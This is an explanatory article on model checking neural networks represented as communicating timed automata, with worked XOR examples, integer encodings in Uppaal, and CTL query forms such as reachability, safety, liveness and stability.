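# Model checking neural networks encoded as communicating automata

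## What are communicating timed automata, and what does a model checker do with them?

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a model of a system meets a requirement. Engineers use it mostly on hardware, communication protocols and controllers. Since 2005 a few research groups have also used it on neural networks, which they represent as sets of communicating automata. A communicating automaton is a state machine with its own data that exchanges messages with others over named channels. Each neuron becomes one automaton, and each connection between two neurons becomes a channel. Many of the models also contain clocks, which makes them timed automata. A program called a model checker then examines every behaviour the automata can produce together and reports whether the requirement holds. A simulation would cover only some of those behaviours.

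### Neural network terms

A neuron in an artificial network receives numbers from other neurons, the activations of those neurons. It multiplies each activation by a weight, which belongs to the connection, and adds the products to obtain its net input. Positive weights excite the receiving neuron and negative weights inhibit it. The neuron then puts the net input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the result is its own activation. Bowman and Su (2011), in *Cognition, Concurrency Theory and Reverberations in the Brain*, give the sigmoid as

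σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x + b)))

where b is a constant bias and g, the gain, sets the steepness of the curve. Take a neuron with two inputs of 1, both weights at 0.2, no bias and a gain of 1. Its net input is 0.4 and its activation is about 0.60. With a gain of 3 the same net input gives about 0.77.

A neural network usually has an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. In a feedforward network, activation travels only in that direction. A recurrent connection carries activation back to an earlier layer or between neurons in the same layer, which makes the network's behaviour much harder to predict. Bowman and Su illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other, so that the more strongly excited one wins and suppresses the other. Adding a second pair of units that only receives the first pair's output changes nothing. If the second pair also inhibits the first,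 there is no longer a clear winner. Strengthening the inhibitory bias on the second pair from −1 and −2 to −10 restores the winner, even though the first pair is unchanged.

Backpropagation is the standard method of training a layered network. It compares the network's output for a training pattern with the target output, carries the error back through the layers, and changes every weight by a small step that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Even for simple tasks, the patterns may have to be presented hundreds or thousands of times.

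One such task is XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No network with a single layer of weights can learn it. Suppose an output neuron outputs 1 when its net input exceeds a threshold θ. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so θ is at least 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so both weights exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1). A network with a hidden layer can learn XOR. Bowman and Su compare XOR, which is tiny but hard for its size, to the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in concurrent programming.

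Neurons in spiking neural networks send brief pulses and encode information in the timing of those pulses. *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning* (De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa, 2018) places these networks in a third generation, after networks of simple threshold units and networks with real-valued activations such as the sigmoid.

### Locations, clocks and channels

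*A Tutorial on Uppaal* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2005) introduces the Uppaal model checker with the usual first example of a timed automaton, a lamp. The lamp has three locations, connected by edges: off, low and bright. Pressing the button when the lamp is off moves it to low and resets a clock, y, to zero. The next press moves it to bright if it comes soon after the first (y < 5), or back to off if it comes later (y ≥ 5). Pressing the button when the lamp is bright turns it off. The conditions on y are called guards, and a move can take place only if its guard holds.

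A timed automaton consists of a set of locations, one of them initial; a set of clocks; a set of actions; a set of edges, each with an action, a guard and a list of clocks to reset; and a function that gives every location an invariant. All clocks advance at the same rate, and an edge can reset one while the others keep running. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, chose real-valued clocks because a model with whole time steps fixes the smallest step in advance, which limits its accuracy. They let guards compare a clock with a constant but not add clock values together, because with addition no algorithm can answer the basic questions about such automata in every case.

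An invariant is a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays in a location. Invariants are needed because a guard permits a move but never forces it. Behrmann and colleagues illustrate this with an automaton that has one location and one edge, which loops back to it. The edge has the guard x ≥ 2 and resets x. With the guard alone, the automaton may take the edge at any time once x reaches 2, or never. Adding the invariant x ≤ 3 forces it to take the edge while x is between 2 and 3. If the upper bound is put in the guard instead, as 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, the automaton can wait until x passes 3, after which the guard can never hold again. The automaton is then in a deadlock, a state from which no further move is possible however long it waits.

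The Uppaal documentation warns modellers not to mistake an invariant for a requirement that the tool will test, because a state that violates an invariant does not exist in the model. An invariant that is too strict therefore removes behaviour without the tool reporting a failed requirement.

A second automaton presses the lamp's button. It has one location, idle, and one edge, which sends on the channel press. Modellers write press! for sending and press? for receiving. On a binary channel, one sender synchronises with one receiver. Both guards must hold, and both automata move at the same instant. A sender with no ready receiver has to wait. If several pairs could synchronise, any of them may, and the model checker must consider each. Under Uppaal's rules, the sender's assignments run before the receiver's, so the sender can pass a number, such as a neuron's activation, by writing it to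 a shared variable that the receiver reads in the same step.

A broadcast channel connects one sender with any number of receivers. Every automaton that can receive at that moment must do so, and the sender can send even if no automaton can receive. This suits a neuron whose pulse reaches many others at once.

Two more features control when time may pass. An urgent channel forbids delay whenever automata can synchronize over it. The lecture slides *uppaal modeling* use one to make an automaton move as soon as a variable i equals 5. The automaton's edge has the guard i == 5 and receives on an urgent channel, and a helper automaton is always ready to send. Uppaal does not accept clock guards on such edges, so the lamp's button could not be an urgent channel. An urgent button would make little sense anyway, because the lamp and user are always ready to synchronize, so time could never pass.

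Time cannot pass while an automaton is in an urgent location, but other automata may move before it leaves. A committed location also stops time, and it requires the next move of the whole system to leave a committed location. Modellers use committed locations to join several steps into one that no other automaton can interrupt.

### Several automata as one system

Once the automata run side by side, only the system as a whole has a state. A state consists of the locations of all automata together with the values of all variables and clocks. The lamp has three locations but infinitely many states, because y can take any value from zero upwards. Leaving out the user, who is always idle, one possible course of events is

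(off, y = 0) → (off, y = 3) → (low, y = 0) → (low, y = 0.5) → (bright, y = 0.5) → (bright, y = 1000).

A path is a sequence of steps that starts in the initial state. The system can take a step by letting time pass, which raises all clocks by the same amount, provided every invariant holds throughout. One automaton can also move alone along an edge without a channel, or several can move together over a channel.

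De Maria and colleagues give a short run of two automata with one clock and broadcast channels. The automata start in locations l1 and l3 with x = 0. After one time unit, the first automaton broadcasts, moves to l2 and resets x. It can do this even though the second automaton is not ready to receive and stays in l3. After two delays of 0.5, a second broadcast takes the system to (l2, l4) with x = 1.

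Automata that do not communicate can move in any order, and the combined system contains all the orders, which is called interleaving. Two automata that each make a single independent move give four combinations of locations and two possible orders. Ten of them give 1,024 combinations and 3,628,800 orders. Messages reduce these numbers because a neuron cannot move until other neurons have sent its inputs, but the growth, known as state explosion, remains the main practical obstacle to the method.

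### Model checking, and two tools for it

The model checking problem is to decide whether a formula φ holds at a state q of a model M, where q is normally the initial state. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens along paths. For the lamp, "the light can become bright" is true because a quick double press leads there, but "the light will eventually become bright" is false because the user may never press.

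A model checker can settle such questions by exhaustive search only if the number of cases is finite, but a real-valued clock can take infinitely many values. Alur and Dill solved this by grouping clock values that leave the same future moves open. The only constant in the lamp's guards is 5, so y = 6 and y = 1000 belong to the same group. Their construction divides the values of y into twelve groups, which with three locations gives at most 36 cases.

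Researchers commonly evaluate learning algorithms by simulating them from many different starting weights, and they must stop each run at a more or less arbitrary point. Bowman and Su argue that such runs can reveal an instability in learning but cannot rule it out. A model checker's exhaustive search can in principle rule it out, but only for the starting weights that the modeller has put in.

Nearly all the early work on neural networks used one of two model checkers, Uppaal or SPIN. Uppaal, from Uppsala University and Aalborg University, works on networks of timed automata with added integer variables. Its queries are branching-time formulas, which can require a property to hold on all paths or on at least one. According to its documentation, Uppaal's exhaustive queries do not support floating-point numbers, which makes it awkward to model weights and activations. SPIN takes models written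 in its own language, PROMELA, and does not have the clocks used in timed automata. Its formulas are linear-time, meaning that each describes a single path, and a model satisfies a formula if every path does.

### A short history

L. S. Smith published a general mathematical framework for specifying neural networks in 1992, without automatic simulation or verification. Alur and Dill published the full theory of timed automata in 1994, and the first version of Uppaal followed in 1995. A group at the University of Kent combined the formal specification of neural networks with timed automata. In *Symbolic encoding of neural networks using communicating automata*, a position paper presented at a workshop in Edinburgh, Su, Bowman and Wyble (2005) modelled a network trained by backpropagation and checked it with Uppaal. Their intended application was neural controllers. The group's later work moved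 towards neuroscience. In *Analysing neurobiological models using communicating automata*, Su, Gomez and Bowman (2014) used SPIN to study learning algorithms and Uppaal to study a model of visual attention.

Separate work on spiking networks began in 2016. Clocks fit these networks more naturally, because a spiking neuron's computation depends on time. *Spiking Neural Networks as Timed Automata* (Ciatto, De Maria and Di Giusto, 2017) models each neuron as an automaton that gathers input for a fixed period, broadcasts a signal if its potential passes a threshold, and then rests. Later work uses related formalisms. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) replaces timed automata with Markov chains, in which moves between states have probabilities, and uses the model checker PRISM to compute how likely a property is to hold. *Petri Net Description of Biological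 Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping* (2026) models the neuron as a timed Petri net, a network of places and transitions through which tokens move, and derives a formula for the neuron's worst-case response time.

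## How is a neural network turned into a set of automata?

The Kent group's first model, from 2005, represents a small neural network that has to learn XOR. The network has two input neurons (I1 and I2), two hidden neurons (H1 and H2) and one output neuron (O1). Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, with four connections from input to hidden and two from hidden to output, each with its own weight. The group wanted a model without a central program because control in the brain appears to be spread over many parts that work at the same time.

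### Modules and messages

The model has three modules. NeuralNet is the network, Environment presents the training patterns and collects the outputs, and Tester checks for a missed deadline. NeuralNet contains an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, each made up of neurons. Uppaal does not nest automata, so the model becomes a flat list of seven automata, consisting of five neurons, Environment and Tester.

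The layers make the model easier to read, but they are not independent parts. Bowman and Su compare them with components in process calculi, which are formal languages for systems of communicating processes. A stop-and-wait protocol, in which the sender waits for an acknowledgement before it sends again, still works that way when it is placed in a larger system. A layer of neurons may behave differently in a larger network, as the two competing units with feedback illustrate. A modeller therefore cannot check the hidden layer once and assume the result holds in a larger network.

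The Kent group writes a message from I1 to H1 as

port ! I1 ! H1 ? a

where port is a name that all messages share, I1 is the sender, H1 is the receiver and a is the activation. An exclamation mark precedes a value that the automaton supplies, and a question mark precedes a value that it receives. The line above is therefore H1's half of the exchange. I1's half ends in ! a. The halves fit together only if both name the same sender and receiver, so H2 cannot pick up a message meant for H1. The sender's name also tells H1 which weight to apply.

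Uppaal's channels carry no data, so the modeller can declare a channel for each pair of neurons and pass the activation through a shared variable. The variable's value is not needed once the receiver has copied it. According to the Uppaal documentation, a modeller can mark such a variable as "meta", and the tool then treats two states as equal if they differ only in meta variables. This avoids storing separate states that differ only in an activation that has already been copied. If a weight were marked as meta, the model checker could treat the network's state after a round of training as one it had already visited, and it would then never explore the later rounds.

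The modeller must also decide the order in which Environment presents the four XOR patterns. A fixed rotation gives a single sequence. If Environment can present any pattern each time, ten presentations allow 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million, and each may leave the network with different weights.

### The neuron automaton

Each neuron cycles through three locations, Input, Middle and Output, and has its own clock, t. A neuron k receives from neurons i and sends to neurons j.

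The neuron starts in Input, where it waits for the activations of all the neurons that feed it. Once it has them, it sets t to 0 and moves to Middle. Middle has the invariant t ≤ Ω, and the edge out of it has the guard t = Ω. Together they keep the neuron there for exactly Ω units of time. This is the time it needs for its calculation:

η = Σᵢ wᵢₖ aᵢ

aₖ = σ(η)

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k, aᵢ is the activation that i sent, η is the net input and σ is the sigmoid. The neuron then moves to Output, sends aₖ to every neuron j, changes its incoming weights and returns to Input. The rule for the weights is

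wᵢₖ := wᵢₖ + ε δₖ aᵢ

where ε is the learning rate and δₖ measures how far neuron k is in error. The group set ε to 0.05 and Ω to 5. It chose the value of Ω arbitrarily, without any claim about real neurons, and expected engineers to replace it with a realistic figure in an application.

The group's diagram shows a neuron with only one input and one output. H1 has two inputs, so its automaton has to detect when both have arrived, which it could do with a counter. The first message raises the counter to 1 and returns the automaton to Input, and the second moves it to Middle.

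Input and Output have no invariants, so with ordinary channels a neuron could delay a message for any length of time, even if the receiver is ready. The model checker would have to consider those delays, and any deadline for learning could be missed. Urgent channels prevent such delays, and Uppaal accepts them here because the edges that carry messages have no clock guards.

The error δₖ comes from outside the neuron, and the group did not explain its calculation. In standard backpropagation with a sigmoid of gain 1, the error of the output neuron is

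δₒ = (target − aₒ) · aₒ · (1 − aₒ)

and the error of a hidden neuron h is

δₕ = wₕₒ · δₒ · aₕ · (1 − aₕ).

A hidden neuron's error depends on the activation of the output neuron, O1. But O1 can compute its activation only after the hidden neurons, H1 and H2, have sent theirs. In the 2005 diagram, a neuron sends its activation and changes its weights on the same edge, and the diagram doesn't show how a hidden neuron waits for its error.

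### One forward pass

Suppose that all six weights are 0.2, there are no biases and the gain is 1. Suppose also that the input neurons pass on the pattern unchanged and without delay, and that all channels are urgent. Environment presents the pattern (1, 0), whose target is 1.

At time 0, I1 sends the activation 1 to H1 and H2, and I2 sends them 0. Each hidden neuron now has both inputs, so it resets its clock and enters Middle. Nothing more can happen until time 5, when both clocks reach Ω. Each hidden neuron's net input is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2, so its activation is σ(0.2), about 0.550. Still at time 5, both send this value to O1, which resets its own clock and enters Middle.

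O1 leaves Middle at time 10, when its clock reads 5. H1's clock reads 10 by then, because H1 has not reset it. O1's net input is 0.2 × 0.550 + 0.2 × 0.550 = 0.220, and its activation is about 0.555. O1 sends this value to Environment. The target is 1, so the output is on the correct side of 0.5, but only by about 0.055.

For (0, 0), the messages and times are the same. Each hidden neuron has a net input of 0 and an activation of σ(0) = 0.5. O1 therefore has a net input of 0.2 and an activation of about 0.550. The target is 0, but this output is closer to 1.

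| Input | Target | Hidden activations | Output | Side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 | wrong |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.550 | 0.555 | correct |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.550 | 0.555 | correct |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.599 | 0.560 | wrong |

All four outputs exceed 0.5 because all the weights are positive. Training has to lower the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) below 0.5 while keeping the other two above it, and each step is very small. After (0, 0), O1's error is about −0.136, so the weight from H1 to O1 falls by 0.05 × 0.136 × 0.5, from 0.2 to about 0.1966. The weights from the input neurons do not change, because both inputs were 0. If the first pattern is (1, 0) instead, the weight from H1 to O1 rises by about 0.0030 and the weight from I1 to H1 by 0.00027.

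Equal weights make the arithmetic easy to follow, but this network could never learn XOR starting from them. H1 and H2 would always receive the same corrections and remain copies of each other. Without biases, O1's net input would have the same sign for all four patterns. The Kent group avoided this by choosing random starting weights around 0.2.

### Updating the layers in order

Bowman and Su describe a later version of the neuron with the locations Input, Output and Learn. The neuron collects activations at Input and computes its own activation on the way to Output. This computation is closer to biology than the 2005 one. The neuron calculates how strongly its inputs excite and inhibit it, then its membrane potential (the voltage across the cell's surface), and finally its activation. It sends the activation from Output and updates its weights at Learn. Because learning has a separate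 location, a hidden neuron can send its activation first and change its weights once its error is available.

The group wrote these models for SPIN, where the order of events replaces clocks and delays, and left out Middle and Ω. Environment puts the patterns on the input and output layers and calculates the errors. The group could use the same neuron automaton for different learning algorithms by changing only the rule at Learn.

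Each neuron in this design changes its own weights. In one of De Maria and colleagues' spiking models, a single committed location instead changes the parameters of the whole network and then broadcasts a restart message to all neurons.

In every cycle, the input layer updates first, then the hidden layer, and then the output layer. In a feedforward network, the connections already determine this order because no neuron can calculate before it has its inputs, but they no longer do so when some connections are recurrent. If O1 also sent its activation back to H1, and each waited for the other's new activation, the model would deadlock. To avoid this, a neuron uses the current cycle's activation from earlier layers and the previous cycle's activation from later layers.

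Suppose the new connection from O1 to H1 has a weight of 0.2, O1's activation starts at 0, and the input pattern is (1, 0). The feedback changes nothing in the first cycle, and O1 reaches 0.555. In the second cycle, with the same pattern and no learning, H1 has a net input of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.555 = 0.311 and an activation of about 0.577. H2 receives no feedback and stays at 0.550, while O1 rises slightly to 0.556. If all neurons instead updated at once from the previous cycle's values, the network would go through different activations, because the pattern would take several cycles to reach O1. A model-checking result therefore applies to the network with a particular update order.

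### Real numbers in a tool built for integers

In theory, communicating automata can hold any kind of data. Su and colleagues call theirs "data-rich" because they add rich data types to classic automata. Model checkers support a much narrower range of data. *Formal modeling of connectionism using concurrency theory* (Su, Bowman and Wyble, 2006) first describes a network as communicating automata and then implements it as timed automata for Uppaal, which requires putting the weights and activations in a form the tool can handle.

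Uppaal's ordinary variables are bounded integers. They range from −32,768 to 32,767 by default, and according to the Uppaal documentation, any assignment outside the range aborts the verification. Softpedia's *What's new in Uppaal 4.1.19 Rev 5649 Development Snapshot* lists floating-point variables as new in version 4.1.16, dated December 2014, so the Kent group could not have used them in 2005. The group did not state how it represented real numbers in that model. SPIN also has no floating-point type, and Bowman and Su do not explain how real numbers were represented in their summary of the SPIN models.

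The usual solution is to store each number as an integer multiple of a small unit. With a unit of 0.001, the weight 0.2 becomes 200 and the activation 1 becomes 1,000. Multiplying two such numbers multiplies the scale as well, so the neuron must divide the result by 1,000. For H1 and the pattern (1, 0), this gives

(200 × 1,000 + 200 × 0) / 1,000 = 200.

The sigmoid needs an exponential, which integer arithmetic does not provide. The modeller calculates its values beforehand and stores them in the model as a constant array. The entry for 200 is 550. O1 then calculates

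(200 × 550 + 200 × 550) / 1,000 = 220,

and the entry for 220 is 555. These are the results of the forward pass, in thousandths. The sum before the division is 220,000, far above the default maximum. If the model stores it in a variable, the modeller has to declare a wider range. The Uppaal documentation lists a 32-bit integer type that is easily large enough. Its division drops the remainder, so that 5 / 3 is 1.

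*Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses the same idea with powers of two. The paper checks hardware designs rather than neural networks. A trained network supplies a candidate proof that a design meets its requirement, and a solver then checks the candidate. To use solvers that work on integers, the paper replaces each network parameter θ with an integer close to 2ᶠ · θ, where f is the number of binary digits after the point. With f = 10, the weight 0.2 becomes 205, since 0.2 × 1,024 is 204.8.

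The sigmoid table also needs a range and a step size. For net inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.001, it has 16,001 entries. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the modeller can store half of them and calculate the rest. Beyond ±8 the sigmoid rounds to 0 or 1 at this scale. A step of 0.1 would need only 161 entries, but it would be too coarse for the XOR network. O1's net inputs for (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 0.200 and 0.220. Both would use the entry for 0.2, so the network would give the same output for both patterns.

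Learning needs finer units than a forward pass does. In the example, the weight from I1 to H1 rose by 0.00027. At a scale of 1,000 that is about a quarter of a unit, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. At a scale of 10,000 it is 2.7 units, enough to change the weight. But the default integer range then covers only weights between about −3.28 and 3.28, so the modeller has to widen it for the weights too. Finer units also increase the number of different weight values that the model checker may have to store.

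Current versions of Uppaal have a floating-point type, double, but according to its documentation the exhaustive engine ignores variables of this type, which may give unexpected results. A modeller who stored activations as doubles might therefore get a verdict that does not take the activations into account.

Doubles work in Uppaal's statistical mode, which runs many random simulations and estimates how probable a property is. This mode also has an exponential function, so a modeller can write the sigmoid directly. However, it does not search exhaustively, and exhaustive search was the reason for using a model checker. According to the Uppaal documentation, both modes can work on the same model as long as doubles do not affect its logic, for example through guards. This seldom helps with a neural network, because queries are usually about its activations.

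### One automaton per neuron, or one for the whole network

A modeller can also put the whole network into a single automaton. Uppaal allows functions in a language similar to C, with loops but without recursion, and it executes each function as one uninterrupted step. If sig is a function that looks up the sigmoid table, the forward pass takes three lines:

```
h1  = sig((w[0]*x1 + w[1]*x2) / 1000);
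h2  = sig((w[2]*x1 + w[3]*x2) / 1000);
out = sig((w[4]*h1 + w[5]*h2) / 1000);
```

The automaton needs one location and one edge. Environment supplies x1 and x2, the automaton calls the function, and out contains the result. Both encodings produce the same numbers, but their models contain different events, so queries can refer to different things in each.

With one automaton per neuron, a query can refer to H1's location, clock or activation at any moment. For example, it can check that O1 never begins its calculation before both hidden neurons have sent their activations. A mistake in the counter at Input could break this requirement, and the model checker would find it. In the function, the order of the lines fixes the order of the calculations, and a query cannot refer to any moment between them. If h1 and h2 are local variables of the function, a query cannot refer to the hidden activations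 either. The modeller can make them readable by declaring them outside the function, but they then become part of every state.

The two encodings differ in the same way on timing. Suppose H1 takes 3 units of time, H2 takes 7 and O1 takes 5. With separate automata, O1 waits until time 7 and sends its output at time 12, and the model checker calculates these times from the three delays. A single automaton can only wait for 12 units before it produces the output. The modeller has to calculate that figure beforehand and cannot use a query to find out which neuron caused the wait.

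Separate automata take more computation to check than the function, which replaces all the messages between neurons with one step. The four messages from the input layer to the hidden layer can arrive in 24 different orders, all of which end with the same activations. At any point, each message has either arrived or not, which gives up to 16 combinations. With four input and four hidden neurons, there are 16 messages and up to 65,536 combinations.

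A modeller can reduce the number of states to check while keeping a separate automaton for each neuron. If I1 always sends before I2, and each sends to H1 before H2, the messages can occur in only one order. The modeller can also use broadcast channels, since a neuron sends the same activation to all its receivers. I1 and I2 then send one message each instead of two. But a broadcast does not wait for its receivers, so a neuron that is still in Middle would miss it.

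Neither encoding avoids the growth in the number of states caused by learning, because the six weights must be part of the state and almost every training step changes some of them. Putting the network into a function removes the states between two weight changes, but does not change the number of different weight settings.

The function can also be outside the model. Uppaal's *External Functions* explains how a model can call functions from a C or C++ library. One example function takes an integer and returns its square root as an integer. An external function could similarly run the real network with its floating-point weights and return the output as a scaled integer. A modeller who wants an exhaustive verdict should first check that the installed version accepts external calls in such queries.

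The same examples include a warning about data that a library keeps between calls. An exhaustive search follows one path for a while, then returns to an earlier state and tries another. Uppaal can then restore its own variables, but not those inside the library. If the library also trained the network, weights learned on the first path would carry over into the second. External functions are therefore suitable at most for a network that no longer learns.

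When a controller contains a trained network, it is natural to treat the network as one component. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock study robots with such controllers. The neurons use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The requirements apply to the software as a whole and may depend on all its components. Attala and colleagues therefore include the network in a behavioural model written in RoboChart, a modelling language for robotics, and combine Isabelle, a general proof assistant, with Marabou, a verifier made for neural networks. Marabou can handle the network's arithmetic, which a model checker for timed automata handles poorly, while the RoboChart model covers what the robot does with the outputs.

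## How is a requirement on the network written?

"The network learns XOR" is too vague for a model checker, so the modeller has to turn it into a query with two levels. A state formula is a condition on a single state, such as O1's activation being above 0.5. A path formula specifies where on the system's paths that condition has to hold, such as at some point on every path.

### State formulas and success

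A model checker evaluates a state formula from one state alone. The formula can refer to locations, variables and clocks. For example, `H1.Middle` is true when H1 is in Middle, and `w[0] > 200` is true when the first weight exceeds 0.2. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, any expression can serve as a state formula if evaluating it does not change the state. A formula can therefore call a function or use `forall` to cover every neuron in a layer. The keyword `deadlock` is true in every deadlock state.

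The Kent group's most important state formula is success. It is true when every output neuron is on the correct side of 0.5 for the current training pattern. The XOR network has only one output neuron, so with activations in thousandths the formula is

`(target == 1 && out > 500) || (target == 0 && out < 500)`

Success concerns one pattern at a time. For the untrained network with all weights at 0.2, it holds for (1, 0) but not for (0, 0). So one state where success holds doesn't show that the network has learned XOR. To cover all four patterns, the requirement has to describe what happens along a path while Environment keeps presenting them.

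Uppaal evaluates state formulas in the initial state and after every complete move. If a sender sets a variable i to 1 and the receiver changes it to 2 in the same exchange, the query `A[] i != 1` (i is never 1) can still hold. For the same reason, if a neuron changes all its weights on one edge, no query can refer to a moment when only some of them have changed.

### Path formulas

A path formula starts with a letter for the paths and a symbol for the states on them. `E` means at least one path, and `A` means all paths. The diamond, `<>`, means at least one state on the path, and the box, `[]`, means all states on it. These give four combinations, and Uppaal adds a fifth form called leads-to.

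| Uppaal form | Symbol | Reading | Class | Example for a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `E<> p` | ∃◊ p | Some path reaches a state where p holds | Reachability | `E<> success`: the network can give a right answer |
| `A[] p` | ∀□ p | p holds in every reachable state | Safety | `A[] not deadlock`: the network never deadlocks |
| `E[] p` | ∃□ p | On some path, p holds in every state | Safety | `E[] not success`: the network may never give a right answer |
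| `A<> p` | ∀◊ p | Every path reaches a state where p holds | Liveness | `A<> success`: the network always ends up giving a right answer |
| `p --> q` | ∀□(p ⇒ ∀◊ q) | Whenever p holds, q holds then or later | Liveness | `In.Spike --> Out.Spike`: an input spike is always followed by an output spike |

The classes are those of Behrmann and colleagues, and a lecture from Aalborg University (2010) also lists `E[]` under safety. Although `E[]` concerns only one path, it can express safety. Behrmann and colleagues give the example of a game, in which a position is safe if the player can still avoid losing. Other authors write F for the diamond and G for the box, so `A[]` becomes AG and `A<>` becomes AF. This is the notation of computation tree logic (CTL), on which Uppaal's queries are based.

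The spike query in the last row is too strong for many neurons. One spike may be too weak to lift the neuron's potential to the threshold, and a resting neuron does not respond to spikes. De Maria and colleagues therefore use a more specific premise, that at least n inputs are about to send a spike while the neuron is collecting input. Their query requires this to lead to an output spike.

Leads-to also does not require a separate output for each input. If three input spikes arrive and one output spike follows, that output satisfies the requirement for all three. An output before an input spike doesn't count for that spike, because every input spike needs an output at the same moment or later.

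Since q may hold at the same moment as p, `Out.Spike --> Out.Spike` is true of every model and cannot show that a neuron keeps firing. De Maria and colleagues solve this with a Boolean variable, e, which flips at each output spike. They check two queries:

```
(Out.Spike && e)  --> (Out.Spike && !e)
(Out.Spike && !e) --> (Out.Spike && e)
```

Each spike must now lead to a different one, but neither query limits how long the next spike may take. The Aalborg lecture lists "leads to within t" as a kind of requirement, but the grammar in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* has no such form. A modeller can instead write the time limit as a safety property. An input spike sets a variable `waiting` to true and resets a clock x, and the next output spike sets `waiting` to false. The query `A[] (waiting imply x <= 20)` then requires an output within 20 time units.

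Uppaal can also calculate a bound instead of checking one the modeller supplies. A `sup` query returns the largest value an integer or clock can reach, and `inf` returns the smallest. For a network that learns, `sup: w[0]` gives the highest value of the first weight during training, which helps the modeller choose that weight's integer range. If Out has a clock s that measures the time since the last output spike, `inf{Out.Spike}: Out.s` gives the shortest gap between spikes.

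### "Can succeed" and "will succeed"

Suppose that the untrained XOR network no longer learns. At the start, Environment chooses either (1, 0) or (0, 0) and presents that pattern for ever. If success is false before the first answer, the possible paths form a tree with two branches:

```
                 start
                /     \
           (1, 0)     (0, 0)
       output 0.555   output 0.550
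          target 1    target 0
           success    never success
```

`E<> success` holds because the left branch reaches success. `A<> success` fails because the right branch never does. The network can therefore succeed, but it isn't certain to. `A<> success` can't hold when `E<> success` fails, because if every path reaches success, at least one does. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020), a set of course slides that reproduces a textbook chapter, describes the two forms as "holds potentially" and "is inevitable".

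A reachability query is still useful as a sanity check while a model is being built. Behrmann and colleagues recommend such checks, for example to find out whether a sender can send a message at all. If `E<> success` fails for a network that should learn XOR, the modeller should look for a mistake in the encoding before studying the learning.

### Turning one form into another

`A[] p` means that p holds in every reachable state. It fails exactly when some reachable state does not satisfy p, which is what `E<> not p` means. Therefore

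`A[] p` = not `E<> not p`.

For example, the safety property "the network never deadlocks" is the negation of "the network can reach a deadlock", so a model checker can establish it by searching for a deadlock and finding none.

The same argument works for `A<> p`, which means that every path contains a state where p holds. It fails exactly when some path contains no such state, so that p is false all the way along. This gives

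`A<> p` = not `E[] not p`.

In the two-branch tree, `A<> success` fails because `E[] not success` holds on the right branch. Leads-to abbreviates a combination of `A[]` and `A<>`, so only `E<>` and `E[]` are independent forms.

The second equation depends on what counts as a path for `E[]`. If the initial state alone were a path, `E[] not success` would hold for any network that does not start with a right answer. Uppaal therefore requires the path to be infinite, to end where no further move is possible, or to end in a state where the system can wait forever while the formula stays true.

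This last case matters for neural networks because a neuron may wait in Output forever if the channels are not urgent. If success is false while it waits, `E[] not success` holds and `A<> success` fails, no matter how well the network learns.

### What a query cannot express

The Kent group wanted more from training than one right answer. At first the network knows nothing about the task. Later it may give right answers and then lose them again as training changes its weights. The requirement was stability, meaning that the network always reaches a state from which success holds for ever:

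∀◊ ∀□ success

In Uppaal's notation this would be `A<> A[] success`, but Uppaal does not accept it as a query. Its grammar allows only an expression after `A<>`, and an expression cannot contain another path formula. CTL allows this nesting.

The closest Uppaal comes to expressing stability is leads-to, its only query form with one path formula inside another. The query `true --> success` means that from every reachable state the system eventually reaches success, so right answers keep recurring. This is stronger than `A<> success`, which a single right answer satisfies, but a network that alternates between right and wrong answers satisfies both queries without being stable. The Kent group worked around this limit on nesting with a test automaton, an extra automaton that monitors the model.

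Uppaal's statistical mode does allow nesting. According to UPPAAL's documentation, it accepts formulas whose operators have time bounds and may contain one another, such as

`<>[0,5000] ([][0,1000] success)`

This means that within 5,000 units the network reaches a point from which success holds for the next 1,000. But the statistical mode only estimates a probability, and requiring success for 1,000 units is weaker than requiring it forever.

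An engineer may accept occasional wrong answers as long as the network can always recover. This requirement also needs nesting, and in CTL it is written ∀□ ∃◊ success. Uppaal has no query for it, and neither does a linear-time tool such as SPIN. In a Cambridge lecture, Gordon uses two small models to show that no linear formula can express it. The first model starts in a state without success and may stay there or move to a permanent success state. The second has only the state without success and stays there forever. Every path of the second model is also a path of the first, so a linear formula that holds on all paths of the first must hold on all paths of the second. But the requirement holds only in the first model, since the second can never reach success.

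### Two meanings of "eventually always"

Linear-time logic has its own version of stability, "eventually always success". It requires each path to have a point after which success holds for the rest of that path. The branching formula ∀◊ ∀□ success requires each path to reach a state from which success holds on all possible continuations. The two sound alike, and in an exchange on Computer Science Stack Exchange, *distinguishing between ctl formulas afg p and afag p using transition sys*, the questioner took them to be equivalent. The reply gives the standard counterexample, a system with three states:

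```
q0 (success)  →  q1 (failure)  →  q2 (success)
```

The system starts in q0 and may stay there for any number of steps, or forever. If it moves to q1, it must then go to q2, where it stays.

The linear formula holds. A path that stays in q0 has success throughout. Any other path lacks success once, in q1, and has it from q2 onwards.

The branching formula does not hold because of the path that stays in q0 forever. No failure occurs on this path, but the system could move to q1 and fail at any point, so the path never reaches a state from which success is guaranteed.

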